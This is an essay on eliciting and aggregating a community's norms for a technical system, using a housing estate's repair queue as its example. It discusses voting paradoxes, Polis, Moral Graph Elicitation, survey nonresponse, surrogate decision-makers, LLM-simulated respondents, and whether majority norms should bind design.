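Blocs A and C rank hazard above waiting time, A and B rank waiting time above cost, and B and C rank cost above hazard. Each of these preferences has a two-to-one majority, so the estate's preferences form a cycle even though every tenant's ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in the eighteenth century.

The chair could then decide the result by choosing the order of the votes. If the members first choose between hazard and waiting time, hazard wins and then loses to cost. If they start with waiting time against cost, waiting time wins and then loses to hazard. Giving points for first and second place doesn't help, because each principle comes first, second and third once each, so they all tie.

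Cycles need not be common. If every tenant picked one of the six possible rankings at random, a large estate would have a cycle about 9% of the time. Real opinions are usually less scattered, and no cycle can occur if at least one principle is never ranked last. The consultant can check for such a principle before the meeting. But if she finds a cycle, the estate has no collective ranking, and any ranking she reports comes from the voting procedure.

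### Agreement across groups

A majority vote can also let a large group outvote a small one every time. Polis, the website that Collective Constitutional AI used, has a score called group-informed consensus that is designed to avoid this. Its software sorts participants into groups by how they voted. For each statement, it calculates the share of each group that agrees, after adding one imaginary vote for and one against so that a handful of votes can't produce 0% or 100%. It then multiplies the shares.

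Suppose the software finds one group of 100 tenants and another of 50:

| Statement | Agree, group of 100 | Agree, group of 50 | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Newborns always go first" | 90 | 10 | 100 | 91/102 × 11/52 = 0.19 |
| "Nobody should wait more than ten days" | 60 | 30 | 90 | 61/102 × 31/52 = 0.36 |

The statement about newborns has more total votes, but the statement about ten days has the higher product. Because the score multiplies the two groups' levels of support, low support in one group lowers the score however popular the statement is in the other. The score is therefore a good way to find statements that both groups might accept.

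But a higher score doesn't show that there is a norm. Four in ten members of each group did not agree with the winning statement, and its higher score means only that it did better than its rival. The score also doesn't measure how strongly people feel. It would be the same whether the 20 tenants in the smaller group who didn't support the ten-day limit were unsure or furious.

The score also depends heavily on how the software groups people. Suppose 20 subletting families all reject a statement that 80 other tenants all support. If the software puts all 100 in one group, that group's share is 81/102, or 0.79, and the families' objection barely lowers it. If it puts the families in a group of their own, their share is 1/22, or 0.05, and the statement has almost no chance of a high score. So the score protects a minority only if the software gives it a separate group, which it can do only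 if the minority's members vote differently from the others on enough of the statements.

Finally, the score favours statements that are too vague to oppose. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) make this complaint about Collective Constitutional AI, whose principles included choosing the response with the most good qualities. On the estate, "repairs should be fair" would score higher than both statements in the table.

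### Models that vote

Another approach leaves disagreements unresolved and combines people's judgements one case at a time. In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues worked with a food charity that had to decide which organisation should receive each donation. Sending food to the nearest organisation saves volunteers' time, but people in a neighbourhood further away may need it more. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff each built a computer model of their own priorities, either by choosing between imaginary recipients or by writing rules. For each donation, every model ranks the possible recipients. The system combines the rankings with the Borda count, which gives last place no points and each higher place one point more than the place below it.

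Lee and colleagues reported that participants felt confident that their models represented their beliefs, and that the process improved procedural fairness and the distribution of food. The process also revealed inconsistencies in how staff made decisions. One advantage is that participants don't have to agree on a general ranking of distance and need. A dissenter's model still votes, and it can affect the result whenever the others are closely divided.

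But the models are only as good as the answers they are built from, and in the later kidney studies, people's answers to close questions varied from one day to the next.

The Borda count can also produce results that are hard to defend, because removing a losing option can change the winner. Suppose five tenants' models rank three repairs. Three models put the Reids' hot water first, Sam's repair second and a dripping tap last. The other two rank the repairs in the order they were reported, with Sam's first, the tap second and the Reids' last. The Reids get 6 points (3 × 2), Sam gets 7 (3 × 1 + 2 × 2) and the tap gets 2, so the plumber goes to Sam. If the tap's owner then fixes it himself and withdraws his request, the Reids beat Sam by three votes to two.

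This may be an acceptable way to settle arguments, but it would be a mistake to infer from the system's decisions that the estate has a norm of sending the plumber to Sam. The decisions also depend on whose models get a vote and how much each vote counts, and somebody has to choose that too.

### Asking which value is wiser

Klingefjord and colleagues think many apparent conflicts between values will disappear if people describe more carefully what matters to them. Their method, Moral Graph Elicitation, also asks people to judge each other's values rather than just vote for their own. They tried it with 500 Americans chosen to be representative by age, sex and political affiliation.

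Each participant picked one of three deliberately divisive prompts that a chatbot might receive. A Christian girl is considering an abortion and asks what to do, a parent asks how to make a 10-year-old do his homework, or a user asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used. The method then works as follows:

1. GPT-4 interviews the participant about what a chatbot should consider in its reply. If someone answers with a slogan, it asks about choices they have made themselves and what they paid attention to.
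2. It writes a "values card" with a title, a summary and a list of things to attend to. The participant can edit the card. Two people who both say "honesty" may end up with different cards, one about admitting the limits of the evidence and another about speaking from the heart.
3. GPT-4 writes short stories about people who move from one value to another. Other participants say whether the person in the story became wiser.
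4. If most of them say yes, the method draws an arrow from the old value to the new one, for that kind of situation. The result is the moral graph.
5. PageRank finds the leading values. An arrow counts for more if it comes from a value that itself did well.

Here, one value is "wiser" than another if someone who learns to choose by the first no longer needs the second. The first may include what was really important about the second, or balance it with other concerns.

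The method took a typical participant 15 minutes, and 97% of participants ended up with a values card. After duplicates were merged, the graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. Afterwards, 89.1% of participants said they felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value had a fair position in the graph, even if others had judged another value wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues also ran two Polis exercises with similar samples, and participants rated their method more favorably than Polis on every relevant question about the process.

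They also found some evidence that the method can detect relevant experience without anyone choosing experts in advance. Among people who said they had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy". As more people took part, this value rose in the PageRank ranking but fell slightly in a ranking by direct votes. The result is encouraging but covers only one value on one topic.

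The graph contained only one small cycle, which the researchers ignored when they ranked the values. This is weak evidence of agreement, because a graph this sparse has few places for a cycle to form. If the graph is connected, linking its 85 values takes 84 arrows, which leaves 16 to close loops. If those 16 made separate triangles and all the arrows pointed at random, about four of the triangles would be cycles. Longer loops would produce fewer cycles, so finding only one could easily be luck.

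A more serious worry is that GPT-4 proposed which values might be wiser versions of which others, then wrote each story to make the change seem like a plausible gain in wisdom. If participants tended to agree with any well-told story, the graph would largely reproduce GPT-4's proposals, and it would have few cycles as long as those proposals were consistent. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the method is vulnerable to the model's bias. A good test would be to write every story in both directions and see whether people still favoured the same value.

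The cards may also be less specific than they look. Participants saw a mix of cards from their own prompt and the other two, and picked the ones that would be wise to apply to their own prompt. They chose cards from their own prompt 38.2% of the time and cards from the others 38.3%. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values generalise to new situations. It may equally mean that many cards are broad enough to suit any prompt. If a card about helping someone to reflect works as well for homework as for abortion, agreement on it shows little about what people think of abortion.

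This matters because the interviews replace the positions that divide people. One participant began with "Abortion is murder" and still arrived at a values card. Another card, about helping the girl find people with more wisdom and life experience, could appeal to people on both sides who would still disagree about whether abortion is wrong. Klingefjord and colleagues would reply that a slogan isn't a value in their sense, and that a chatbot mainly needs to know how to talk to the girl. That is a fair reply for a chatbot giving advice, but it helps much less with a repair queue. Both sides might endorse "treat people in difficulty with respect", but that wouldn't settle whether the plumber should visit the debtor or leave him until next week.

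Klingefjord and colleagues left about 4% of value conflicts out of the graph because they could not resolve them. They also expect some questions to be about who wins and who loses, and suggest using separate models or a vote for those. They did not train a model on the graph, which they reserved for later work, so the study doesn't show how a chatbot that followed the graph would behave.

The main difficulty for the recovery claim is that the method has a different aim. Klingefjord and colleagues explicitly distinguish values, as they define them, from norms, and they want the graph to capture moral learning rather than average opinion. So the tenants may judge a value wisest even though nobody on the estate currently expects others to follow it.

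### What to do with a split

Suppose the consultant has checked the facts and repeated the questions, and the estate is still divided over whether people who owe rent should wait. She has three main options.

The first option is to recommend separate rules. This works best when each group mostly deals with its own members. If the north block expects debtors to wait and the south block doesn't, each could have its own queue, and the plumber could spend alternate days in each. Each rule would accurately reflect its block's view. But a family without heating in the north might have to wait while the plumber fixed taps in the south, unless the blocks agreed on a common rule for emergencies. Debtors in the north would also have good reason to complain. Denning and colleagues warn of similar drawbacks to having several security systems, because medical staff need a system they can use quickly and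 a single one may be safer. Separate rules are less promising if the two camps live on the same staircases.

She can also just report that 55% expect debtors to wait, 45% expect nobody to ask about rent, and each side thinks badly of the other's rule. This is the most accurate answer, and she should give it whatever else she recommends, because a single rule with no mention of the split would make the estate look more united than it is. But an engineer needs a rule to build the queue. If the report gives only the split, the engineer will choose the rule, perhaps without realising that it was controversial.

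The remaining option is a procedure whose result the losers will accept. Political scientists call this acceptance losers' consent, and it matters in practice when people can work around a system. *Value conflicts in enterprise systems*, an ethnographic study of a medium-sized manufacturer, found conflicts between departments over work priorities, dependence on other people's commitments and the fairness of evaluations. It reports that staff used the information in the company's system when they thought it accommodated these conflicts in a balanced and legitimate way, and ignored it when the conflicts seemed too great. Similarly, tenants who reject the repair queue might bypass it by calling the plumber directly.

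Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested one way to increase losers' consent. Their 181 participants, recruited online, considered proposals on the minimum wage, race and gender in hiring, and whether employers should favor domestic workers over foreign ones. Some had a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI about their lives and views, and some saw an interactive display of other people. The researchers assigned the interview and the display at random to separate their effects.

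The display placed each interviewed person by a language model's prediction of their support for the proposal and by how relevant their experience was. Users could dispute the prediction about themselves. Before seeing the decision, they had to look at three people with different positions and listen to recordings of them describing their experiences. Everyone saw decisions that went against their stated preferences.

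People who used the display saw the decisions as more legitimate, reported more trust and understanding, and were more likely to view others as rational and worthy of respect. The display did not consistently make them more curious about others or more willing to engage with them, and hearing opposing views sometimes drew attention to the divisions.

This is decent evidence that hearing people's reasons can make a loss easier to accept. But nobody's wages depended on the outcome, and participants did not have to live alongside the winners afterwards. A tenant who hears why his neighbours think debtors should wait may understand them better and still be angry when his boiler is off. Playing tenants moving recordings might also make them more willing to accept a rule the landlord had imposed, but it would not give him any more right to impose it.

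A sensible plan for the estate is to have both camps explain their reasons, let the members vote, and review the rule after one winter. But if the same 55% win every vote on rent, heating and lifts, the other 45% may stop accepting the results. Giving each side its way on some issues, or drawing lots on the closest ones, might keep the minority's consent for longer.

Tenants who disagree about rent may also share a norm about how to settle arguments. The consultant can test for this by having them play the matching game again, with possible procedures in place of possible rules. If both camps rate a vote at the general meeting "very appropriate" and a decision by the landlord "very inappropriate", she has found a norm they share, even though it doesn't determine whether the debtor should wait.

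## People who cannot or do not take part

A survey of the estate counts only the people who answer it. Some tenants never get the form, some throw it away, and a few are unable to answer it. Some of these people share the norm the consultant is looking for, while others have only an interest that the repair tool could harm. She needs to know why they are missing before she can tell which group they belong to.

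### Why people are missing

| Reason | Example | Is there a norm to recover? |
|---|---|---|
| Not invited | A subletter who isn't on the association's register | Yes, if he and his neighbours have expectations of each other |
| Not reachable | A night-shift worker who is asleep whenever the consultant calls | Yes |
| Unwilling | A tenant who thinks the landlord will read her answers | Yes, and perhaps another about surveys like this one |
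| Unable to speak for themselves | A baby, or a woman with severe dementia | Not for the baby. The woman once shared one, and both have an interest in a warm flat |
| Not yet born | The tenants of 2080 | Not yet, only an interest in what they inherit |
| Dead | Tenants from the estate's early years | A past norm, which is current only if the living still hold it |
| Not human | Swifts nesting under the eaves | No, only an interest in an undisturbed nest |

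People in the first three rows belong to the community, so leaving them out could make the consultant's account of the norm wrong. For the other rows, the main danger is that nobody protects the absent party's interest. The consultant can ask the living tenants about any norms they have concerning these parties, for example that the crew leaves nests alone until the birds have gone.

Researchers can be too quick to decide that someone cannot answer or be reached. Friedman and colleagues describe interviews in which American preschool children gave moral judgements about a robotic dog. In another project, homeless young people wrote stories about mobile phones and safety, and sketched on a local map where they would feel unsafe. A four-year-old on the estate could probably say whether it is fair for a flat with a baby to come first. If the consultant leaves out a group because it was hard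 to reach, she should report how she tried to reach it.

### When most people don't reply

Groves and Couper, in *Designing Surveys Acknowledging Nonresponse*, give a formula for the error that arises when some people don't answer:

bias = share who don't respond × (responders' average − non-responders' average)

Suppose the consultant asks all 400 households whether they approve of priority for newborns. Only 30% reply, and 70% of those approve. If 40% of the rest would approve, then:

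bias = 0.70 × (0.70 − 0.40) = 0.21

True approval is 49%, or 196 households, although the replies showed a comfortable majority.

She can't calculate the bias from the replies. *The Hidden 25 Percent*, an analysis of the 1980 General Social Survey, points out that researchers know how many people didn't respond but not what those people would have answered. From the forms alone, she can say only that approval is somewhere between 21% (if all the non-responders disapprove) and 91% (if they all approve). Approval falls below half if fewer than about 41% of the non-responders approve.

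A survey with a low response rate isn't necessarily badly biased. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) cites a compilation of 59 studies that found very little correlation between non-response and bias. It also describes two surveys, with response rates of 25% and 50%, whose results were statistically indistinguishable on 77 of 84 measures.

The bias is more serious when people's reasons for not replying are related to the question, as with the opponents of the register of births. People who do volunteer work are more likely to answer surveys, so surveys with low response rates tend to overstate volunteering. This happens within demographic groups too, so weighting by age or sex can't remove the bias. The estate could easily have the same problem, because tenants who fill in forms for the association may also be the ones who give up their places for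 neighbours.

The best remedy is to follow up a random sample of the people who didn't reply. Suppose the consultant picks 40 of the 280 silent households and keeps calling until all of them answer. If 16 approve, she would estimate that 49% of the estate approves, with a margin of about ten points either way. That rules out 70% but doesn't show which side has the majority. If only 15 of the 40 ever answer, they may not represent the other 25, and she has the same problem on a smaller scale.

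### Silence and consent

Both the landlord and an opponent of the rule could misread the survey by treating the 280 silent households as if they had voted. The landlord might say that only 36 households disapproved, so the other 91% must be content. The opponent could reply that 79% of households failed to approve the rule.

Silence doesn't meet VSD's criteria for informed consent, which include comprehension, voluntariness and agreement. A form left on the doormat discloses information at best. The tenant may not have opened it, may not read English, or may be afraid to object in writing. She may also be happy with the rule, but the consultant can't tell from her silence.

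Silence can sometimes indicate agreement. Townsend and Lupin, who study how people come to speak for groups, note that someone can gain the authority to do so by taking on the role without anyone objecting. If the chair of a meeting asks for objections to a rule and nobody responds, that is also some evidence of agreement, because everyone present heard the question, knew how the chair would interpret silence, and could easily have objected. Even then, people may keep quiet because they wrongly think nobody else shares their view, as the men in Riyadh might have done. The silence of people who stayed at home is not evidence of this kind, because they were not there to hear the question or object.

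### Organised refusal

A researcher can learn much more from people who refuse together than from people who don't reply. The landlord of Atlantic Plaza Towers, a housing development in Brooklyn, applied to the state's housing agency for permission to install a facial recognition system at the entrance. On 1 May 2019, more than 130 tenants filed a legal opposition, according to Legal Services NYC's *Brooklyn Tenants File Legal Opposition to Landlord's Application* (2019). They rejected the landlord's argument that biometric data is the same as a photograph, and objected to him having unrestricted control over it. In Brooklyn Eagle's *Brownsville tenants say facial recognition tech is a ploy for gentrification* (2019), tenants also said that the technology was bad at recognising black women and that the landlord wanted it to attract richer residents. The landlord later withdrew the application,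 as *Brooklyn landlord does about face facial recognition plan* reports.

If a consultant had asked these tenants where to put the cameras, many might have thrown the form away. She would have counted them as non-responders, even though they had a view on the earlier question of whether to have the system at all.

Their opposition is also better evidence of a norm than 130 private interviews would have been. To organise, people have to tell each other what they think and ask each other to join in. Each person then has reason to believe that the others object and expect her to object too, which is much of what Bicchieri's definition of a norm requires.

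The evidence has limits. The development has about 700 flats, so even if each opponent lived in a different flat, they came from fewer than a fifth of the flats. Some may have signed mainly because a neighbour asked. The campaign may also have created the norm, although a researcher who arrived afterwards would still find one.

It is also unclear whether the norm was about collecting face data or about dealing with this landlord. The tenants' objections to biometric data suggest the former, but their suspicions about gentrification suggest the latter. A researcher could ask whether they would accept the same cameras if tenants ran them, or an ordinary key fob from the landlord. People who would refuse the cameras even then but accept the fob probably object to the technology.

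These tenants could oppose the system formally because the law required the landlord to get permission. On an estate without such a procedure, refusal may look like apathy. The consultant should therefore include "don't build this" among the options on her form.

### Advocates

Subletting families may not want to talk to a consultant whom the landlord could later question. A worker from a housing charity could speak for them without revealing who they are, and may know of problems that no single family would mention.

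But the consultant could easily mistake someone for a spokesperson. Townsend and Lupin describe people whom others take to be speaking for a group, although neither they nor the group agree that they are, sometimes even after they have repeatedly denied it. If the consultant finds one subletter who is willing to talk, she might write "subletters feel that..." in her report. The subletter has told her about himself, and perhaps about what he expects of his neighbours, but nobody chose him to represent the others.

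In *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, the philosopher Linda Alcoff (1991) asks more generally whether it is ever valid to speak for people who are unlike oneself or less privileged, and what would make it valid. She argues that a speaker's social position affects what her words mean and how others receive them, and that privileged people who speak for less privileged people have often reinforced those people's oppression. For example, if the charity worker says that subletters are frightened and need protection, the landlord may take this as a reason to inspect every flat.

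Alcoff accepts that people may sometimes speak for others. If the charity worker said nothing, the families might not be heard, and the landlord's account of them would go unchallenged. But Alcoff wants speakers to examine why they are speaking, take responsibility for what they say, and consider its likely effects. The charity worker could partly meet these conditions by reading her statement to several families first and letting them change it. The consultant should still report it as the advocate's account, since even a conscientious advocate may be wrong about what the families expect.

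### How well relatives do

A relative is the obvious substitute for someone with severe dementia. Doctors often ask relatives what an incapacitated patient would have chosen, and researchers have measured how accurate their answers are. In the usual study, patients who can still answer say which treatments they would want in imaginary situations, and a relative or other surrogate separately predicts what they will say.

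*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reports a review of 16 studies that tested how well surrogates predict patients' treatment preferences. Across 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the surrogates were correct about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than the default next of kin, and discussing the patient's preferences beforehand didn't improve accuracy.

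Accuracy also depended on the situation. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* reports from the same review that surrogates were right 79% of the time about the patient's current health but only 58% of the time about scenarios involving dementia, compared with the 50% expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question. Surrogates did worst on dementia, where doctors are especially likely to need them.

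One likely reason is that people assume others want what they want. In *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019), 153 people in relationships made imaginary end-of-life decisions and predicted their partner's. They generally predicted that their partner would decide much as they did. Talking about such decisions may mainly make people more confident, since discussions between patients and surrogates seem only to make surrogates less likely to say that they don't know (*I Wish I Knew*).

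Shalowitz and colleagues also tested a crude rule based on surveys of the American public. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise doesn't. In the scenarios where they could compare the rule with surrogates, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%, even though only the surrogates knew the patient. These scenarios were probably easier than most, which would explain why the surrogates did better than 68%.

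Even an accurate prediction of a patient's wishes may not settle who should decide for them. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates about software that would make such predictions. Of these, 21 supported the idea, but a major theme was that surrogates should control how treatment decisions are made. They evidently thought that being a relative gave them some right to decide, as well as some knowledge of what the patient would want.

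The percentages don't carry over directly to the estate, since a burst pipe is easier to imagine than a coma, but people there probably also project their own wishes onto others. If the consultant asks a daughter whether her mother would let a newborn go first, she should also ask whether the daughter would. If both answers are yes, the daughter may be attributing her own preference to her mother.

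But she hardly needs the daughter's guess about her mother's wishes to find the norm. Neighbours who lived alongside the mother for 30 years can report what tenants expect of one another. The daughter is more useful on the mother's interests. She may know, for instance, that her mother can't tell when the flat is dangerously cold, which is a good reason for the tool to treat her mother's heating as urgent.

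### Role play and future tenants

Designers sometimes play the part of an absent person or write a story about them. Friedman and colleagues describe researchers who wrote scenarios about phone apps for monitoring teenagers before they studied any families. The researchers then had participants switch roles. For example, a participant would first play a parent who uses the app to monitor their teenager, and then the parent of that teenager's friend. The second parent is an indirect stakeholder whom designers might otherwise forget.

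By playing a subletter, the consultant can easily find questions to ask. She may realize, for example, that she should ask subletters whether they are afraid. But role-play is a poor way to answer that question. Relatives often misjudge people they know well, so she has little reason to trust her guesses about people she has never met.

People who are not yet born cannot be consulted. VSD tries to account for them through multi-lifespan design, which Friedman and colleagues propose because some problems, such as healing after genocide or regrowing old forests, are unlikely to be solved within one lifetime. Technology for such problems has to be robust and adaptable over time. The approach also involves considering what a society should remember and forget.

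On the estate, this might mean recording the reasons for each rule, making the age limit for babies easy to change, and deleting birth records once a child passes that limit. These steps would leave future tenants free to adopt their own norms, without the association claiming to predict them. But a rule that future tenants can easily change may be just as easy for a future landlord to change, so the association should also specify who may change it.

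### Language models as stand-ins

Researchers can also have a language model answer a survey as if it were a particular kind of person, such as a 34-year-old woman who rents in a city. They call a set of these answers a silicon sample. According to *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026), several companies now offer simulated respondents. The consultant could generate answers from 280 simulated tenants in an afternoon.

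The objections to replacing participants with models are partly moral. Agnew and colleagues argue in *The illusion of artificial inclusion* (2024) that it undermines the representation of participants' interests, their inclusion and empowerment in development, and the understanding that researchers gain from dealing with people. Better models might represent participants' interests better, but they would not include or empower participants, because tenants would still have no part in a decision even if a simulation predicted every tenant's answer perfectly.

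Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024), argue that models standing in for people tend to misportray demographic groups and flatten the differences within them. Much of the text about a group comes from outsiders, and training favours likely answers over the full range that real people give. Wang and colleagues found both problems in four models, in studies with 3,200 participants across 16 demographic identities. They also warn that prompting a model to answer as someone with a given identity can treat that identity as if it determined what the person thinks.

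These models are now old, but newer ones have similar problems. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested four, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on an American survey of social attitudes and a survey of values in 63 countries. The researchers gave each model a real respondent's demographic details and compared its answers with that person's. They also built simple predictors, such as a lookup table that returns the most common answer among people with the same details. No model beat the best of these predictors on either survey, and on the international one the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate.

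The models also exaggerated the differences between groups. Americans' political leanings explained about 1.5% of the variation in their confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in a model's answers. Larger models did not exaggerate less.

Flattening and exaggeration can easily occur together. Suppose half of subletters and 40% of other tenants object to a register of births. If nearly every simulated subletter objects and hardly any other simulated tenant does, the simulation hides the disagreement within each group and exaggerates the small difference between them. Chen and colleagues found that, on a task that involved choosing which group to target, the models would have picked the wrong group at least half the time.

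Even when the totals match, the simulated people may not resemble anyone real. Suppose half the tenants support priority for newborns and half object to the register. A simulation could get both figures right but combine the two views in ways that no actual tenant does. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, therefore compared whole sets of answers. They measured the distance from each real respondent to the most similar simulated one, then divided the 95th percentile of these distances by the same figure for the distances between real people. A score of 1 means the simulation covers the population as well as another sample of real people would.

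On two American surveys of 100 questions each, six models scored between 1.20 and 1.37, where lower is better. Drawing each answer separately from the real totals did better than every model, scoring 1.16 on one survey and 1.25 on the other. A statistical method that also used the correlations between questions scored 1.04 and 1.09. More capable models and more reasoning helped in some cases, but no setting the researchers tried beat that method. The comparison is somewhat harsh on the models, because the statistical methods used the answers of the same people they had to match. The consultant has no answers from her 280 silent households, so she couldn't use these methods for them.

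### People who were interviewed and people who were not

The strongest evidence for simulation comes from a different procedure. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had a voice AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, on subjects from their childhood to their views on current issues. The participants also completed surveys and economic games, then repeated them two weeks later. In the revised version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 answered questions as each participant, without seeing that person's own answers to those questions.

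These are the shares of questions from the General Social Survey on which each method matched the participant's original answer:

| Method | Match |
|---|---|
| Always choosing the sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographic details | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

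People's own answers vary, so 79.5% is a more sensible target than 100%. Simulation from interviews and surveys closed about two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer and that target. Simulation from demographic details closed about a twentieth of the gap with the same up-to-date model, so the difference came from what participants had told the researchers about themselves.

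The richer simulations also roughly halved most of the distortions that Park and colleagues measured, such as too little variation between people and too strong a link between attitudes and ideology, but they removed none of them. They predicted what people did with real money in the economic games no better than guessing the average choice.

Simulating someone from a long interview can add something to what that person said, but inventing a person from a demographic label adds very little. A company could easily present evidence for the first method as support for the second, for example by citing the study of 1,052 people while selling answers from invented people.

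Even excellent simulations of the people who took part would not show what the others think. Suppose the consultant interviews all 120 households that replied to her form and simulates them perfectly. The simulations will show the same 70% approval as the replies, and the true figure will still be 49%. To represent the other 280 households, she would have to rely on demographic details or assume that they resemble the ones that replied. Visiting 40 of them would be slower, but it would give her new evidence about their views.

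Simulations might still help her to draft a questionnaire, or to guess how her interviewees would answer a follow-up question. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) similarly concludes that models can complement participants but cannot replace them. She should check any guesses that matter with the tenants. She should also ask their permission before she simulates them, because agreeing to talk about a boiler does not give the landlord permission to find out what a tenant would say about the rent.

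## Whether a community's norms should bind the system

Even a perfect account of a norm doesn't show that a system should follow it. Suppose the consultant finds that 320 of the 400 households think people behind on rent should wait longer for repairs, and expect their neighbours to think so too. The matching game and the caretaker's notebooks agree. An engineer reads her report and reasons as follows:

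1. The tenants hold the norm that debtors wait.
2. So the repair tool should make debtors wait.

This argument needs a further premise, such as "a system that serves a community should follow that community's norms". The consultant's evidence can't establish this premise, because all of it concerns what tenants do, think and expect. A weaker premise, that the community's norms give the engineer some reason to follow them, is easier to believe, but then other reasons could outweigh the norms.

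The norm also shortens most tenants' waits by lengthening those of tenants in arrears. Suppose 40 of 400 households are in arrears, all households report faults equally often, and repairs currently take five days on average for everyone. If the crew can't work faster and debtors wait 14 days, the others wait four (0.1 × 14 + 0.9 × 4 = 5). For each repair, 360 households then wait one day less and 40 wait nine days more. Most tenants therefore benefit from the norm, so its popularity is poor evidence that it is fair.

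### From what people value to what is right

Manders-Huits complains that value sensitive design (VSD) has no method for telling "genuine moral values from mere preferences, wishes, and whims" (quoted in Jacobs and Huldtgren, 2018, *Why value sensitive design needs ethical commitments*). *Value-sensitive design and global digital health* gives the example of some authors who have counted morning tea and a walk in the woods as values. It recommends that designers look for moral values at the start and treat the others only as factors in a trade-off.

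The norm about debtors is harder to set aside than morning tea, because tenants defend it on moral grounds. They say that people who pay for the plumber shouldn't queue behind people who don't. But they may be mistaken about what fairness requires.

Manders-Huits's more serious charge covers this case. If stakeholders' views are the only source of moral guidance in a project, the team treats a fact about what people value as if it showed what is right. She and Jacobs and Huldtgren call this the naturalistic fallacy. (Many philosophers keep that name for G. E. Moore's objection to defining "good" in natural terms, and credit David Hume with the point about "is" and "ought".)

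Jacobs and Huldtgren propose that VSD teams adopt an explicit ethical theory. They doubt that a single abstract principle, such as maximising utility, can settle practical cases, or that a team can reason from case to case without a principle for judging which cases are alike. They prefer mid-level theories, which start from several principles suited to a particular field. Each principle creates an obligation that holds unless an equal or stronger one conflicts with it, and the team specifies who must do what, when and how. One of their examples is the set of principles that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress developed for medical ethics.

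On the estate, a principle against causing harm might become "nobody spends a winter night without heating because of unpaid rent". A principle of fairness might become "people who pay don't wait behind people who could pay but choose not to". Utilitarians and Kantians could both accept these rules for their own reasons, which is much of why the theory appeals to Jacobs and Huldtgren. But the rules conflict when a tenant who could easily pay but doesn't loses his heating in January. Under the theory, the consultant has to weigh one principle against the other, and Jacobs and Huldtgren acknowledge the criticism that people weigh such principles very differently.

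The consultant also has to choose the moral theory. According to slides published by KNVI, a Dutch association of information professionals, moral theories conflict and nobody agrees which is right, so adopting one doesn't settle moral disagreement. *Ethics and Values in Design* observes that Jacobs and Huldtgren leave the choice to designers. If the consultant's theory favours the debtors, 320 households can fairly ask why it should overrule them. An explicit theory gives them reasons they can examine and dispute, which is better than an unexplained decision, but it doesn't give her the authority to decide.

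### Too deferential or too sure of itself

VSD's defenders can reply that it never treated stakeholders' opinions as final. Friedman and colleagues point out that slavery isn't acceptable just because a group believes in it. They also describe how the team behind the land-use simulation, UrbanSim, committed itself to fairness, accountability and democracy. The team took fairness to rule out favouring any mode of transport, so it would have turned down a resident who wanted the simulation to favour cars.

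This defends the founders' intentions well, but the method is still incomplete. The UrbanSim team chose three sensible values, yet VSD doesn't say how to justify such a choice to someone who rejects it.

The founders claimed, based on psychology and anthropology, that people everywhere hold certain values. They noted, for example, that even Inuit families in an igloo have conventions that protect some privacy. Jacobs and Huldtgren point out that even if this empirical claim is true, it shows only what people value. Similarly, even if all 400 households agreed about debtors, the engineer's argument would still lack a premise.

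Alan Borning, one of VSD's founders, and Michael Muller had the opposite worry, that VSD claims too much. In 2012 they argued that it should temper its position on universal values. They also complained that VSD researchers wrote in a disembodied voice, which made them sound more authoritative and impartial than they were. In *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence*, Cociancig and Heuer (2026) report that the founders were once certain that some values are universal, but that by 2019 Friedman and Hendry wrote that VSD has no definitive answer to that question.

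Both criticisms can be right. The consultant would defer too much if she copied the norm about debtors into the tool without question, and claim too much if she left it out in the name of human values without saying that the judgement was hers. It would be more honest to write, "Most tenants want this rule. I advise against it because I think it is cruel to families who can't pay."

### What could fill the gap

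The missing premise might be self-determination, the idea that a community has a right to run its own affairs even if it sometimes runs them badly. This explains why a landlord who finds the custom about newborns sentimental should probably still respect it. But the debtors belong to the community too, and a group's right to govern itself doesn't settle what most of its members may do to the rest. Self-determination is also a reason to follow a community's decisions rather than its norms. Like the men in Riyadh, tenants can misjudge what their neighbours think, and they might vote to abolish a norm they all assumed the others wanted. A tool that followed the norm would then deny them that choice.

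Local knowledge is another possible reason for a community's norms to bind the system. The tenants may have learned from experience that the repair fund runs out when people stop paying. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, discuss the related idea that people know best what is good for them, and note that its defenders must explain cases where people seem to vote against their own interests. A further problem on the estate is that tenants who have always paid know a lot about their own waits, but perhaps very little about why a neighbour is in arrears.

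Steingrüber and Baum also consider Condorcet's jury theorem, according to which the majority of a large group is very likely to be right if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. If 399 voters each had a 55% chance of being right, the majority would be right about 98% of the time, but at 45% each, it would be right about 2% of the time. Tenants who heard the same story in the laundry room about a debtor with a new car aren't judging independently, and the story may have misled them all. The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer, which people who are unsure about the foundations of ethics may not accept. So local knowledge is a reason to take the norm seriously as evidence, but not a reason to obey it. If tenants say the rule gets people to pay, the consultant can check whether it does.

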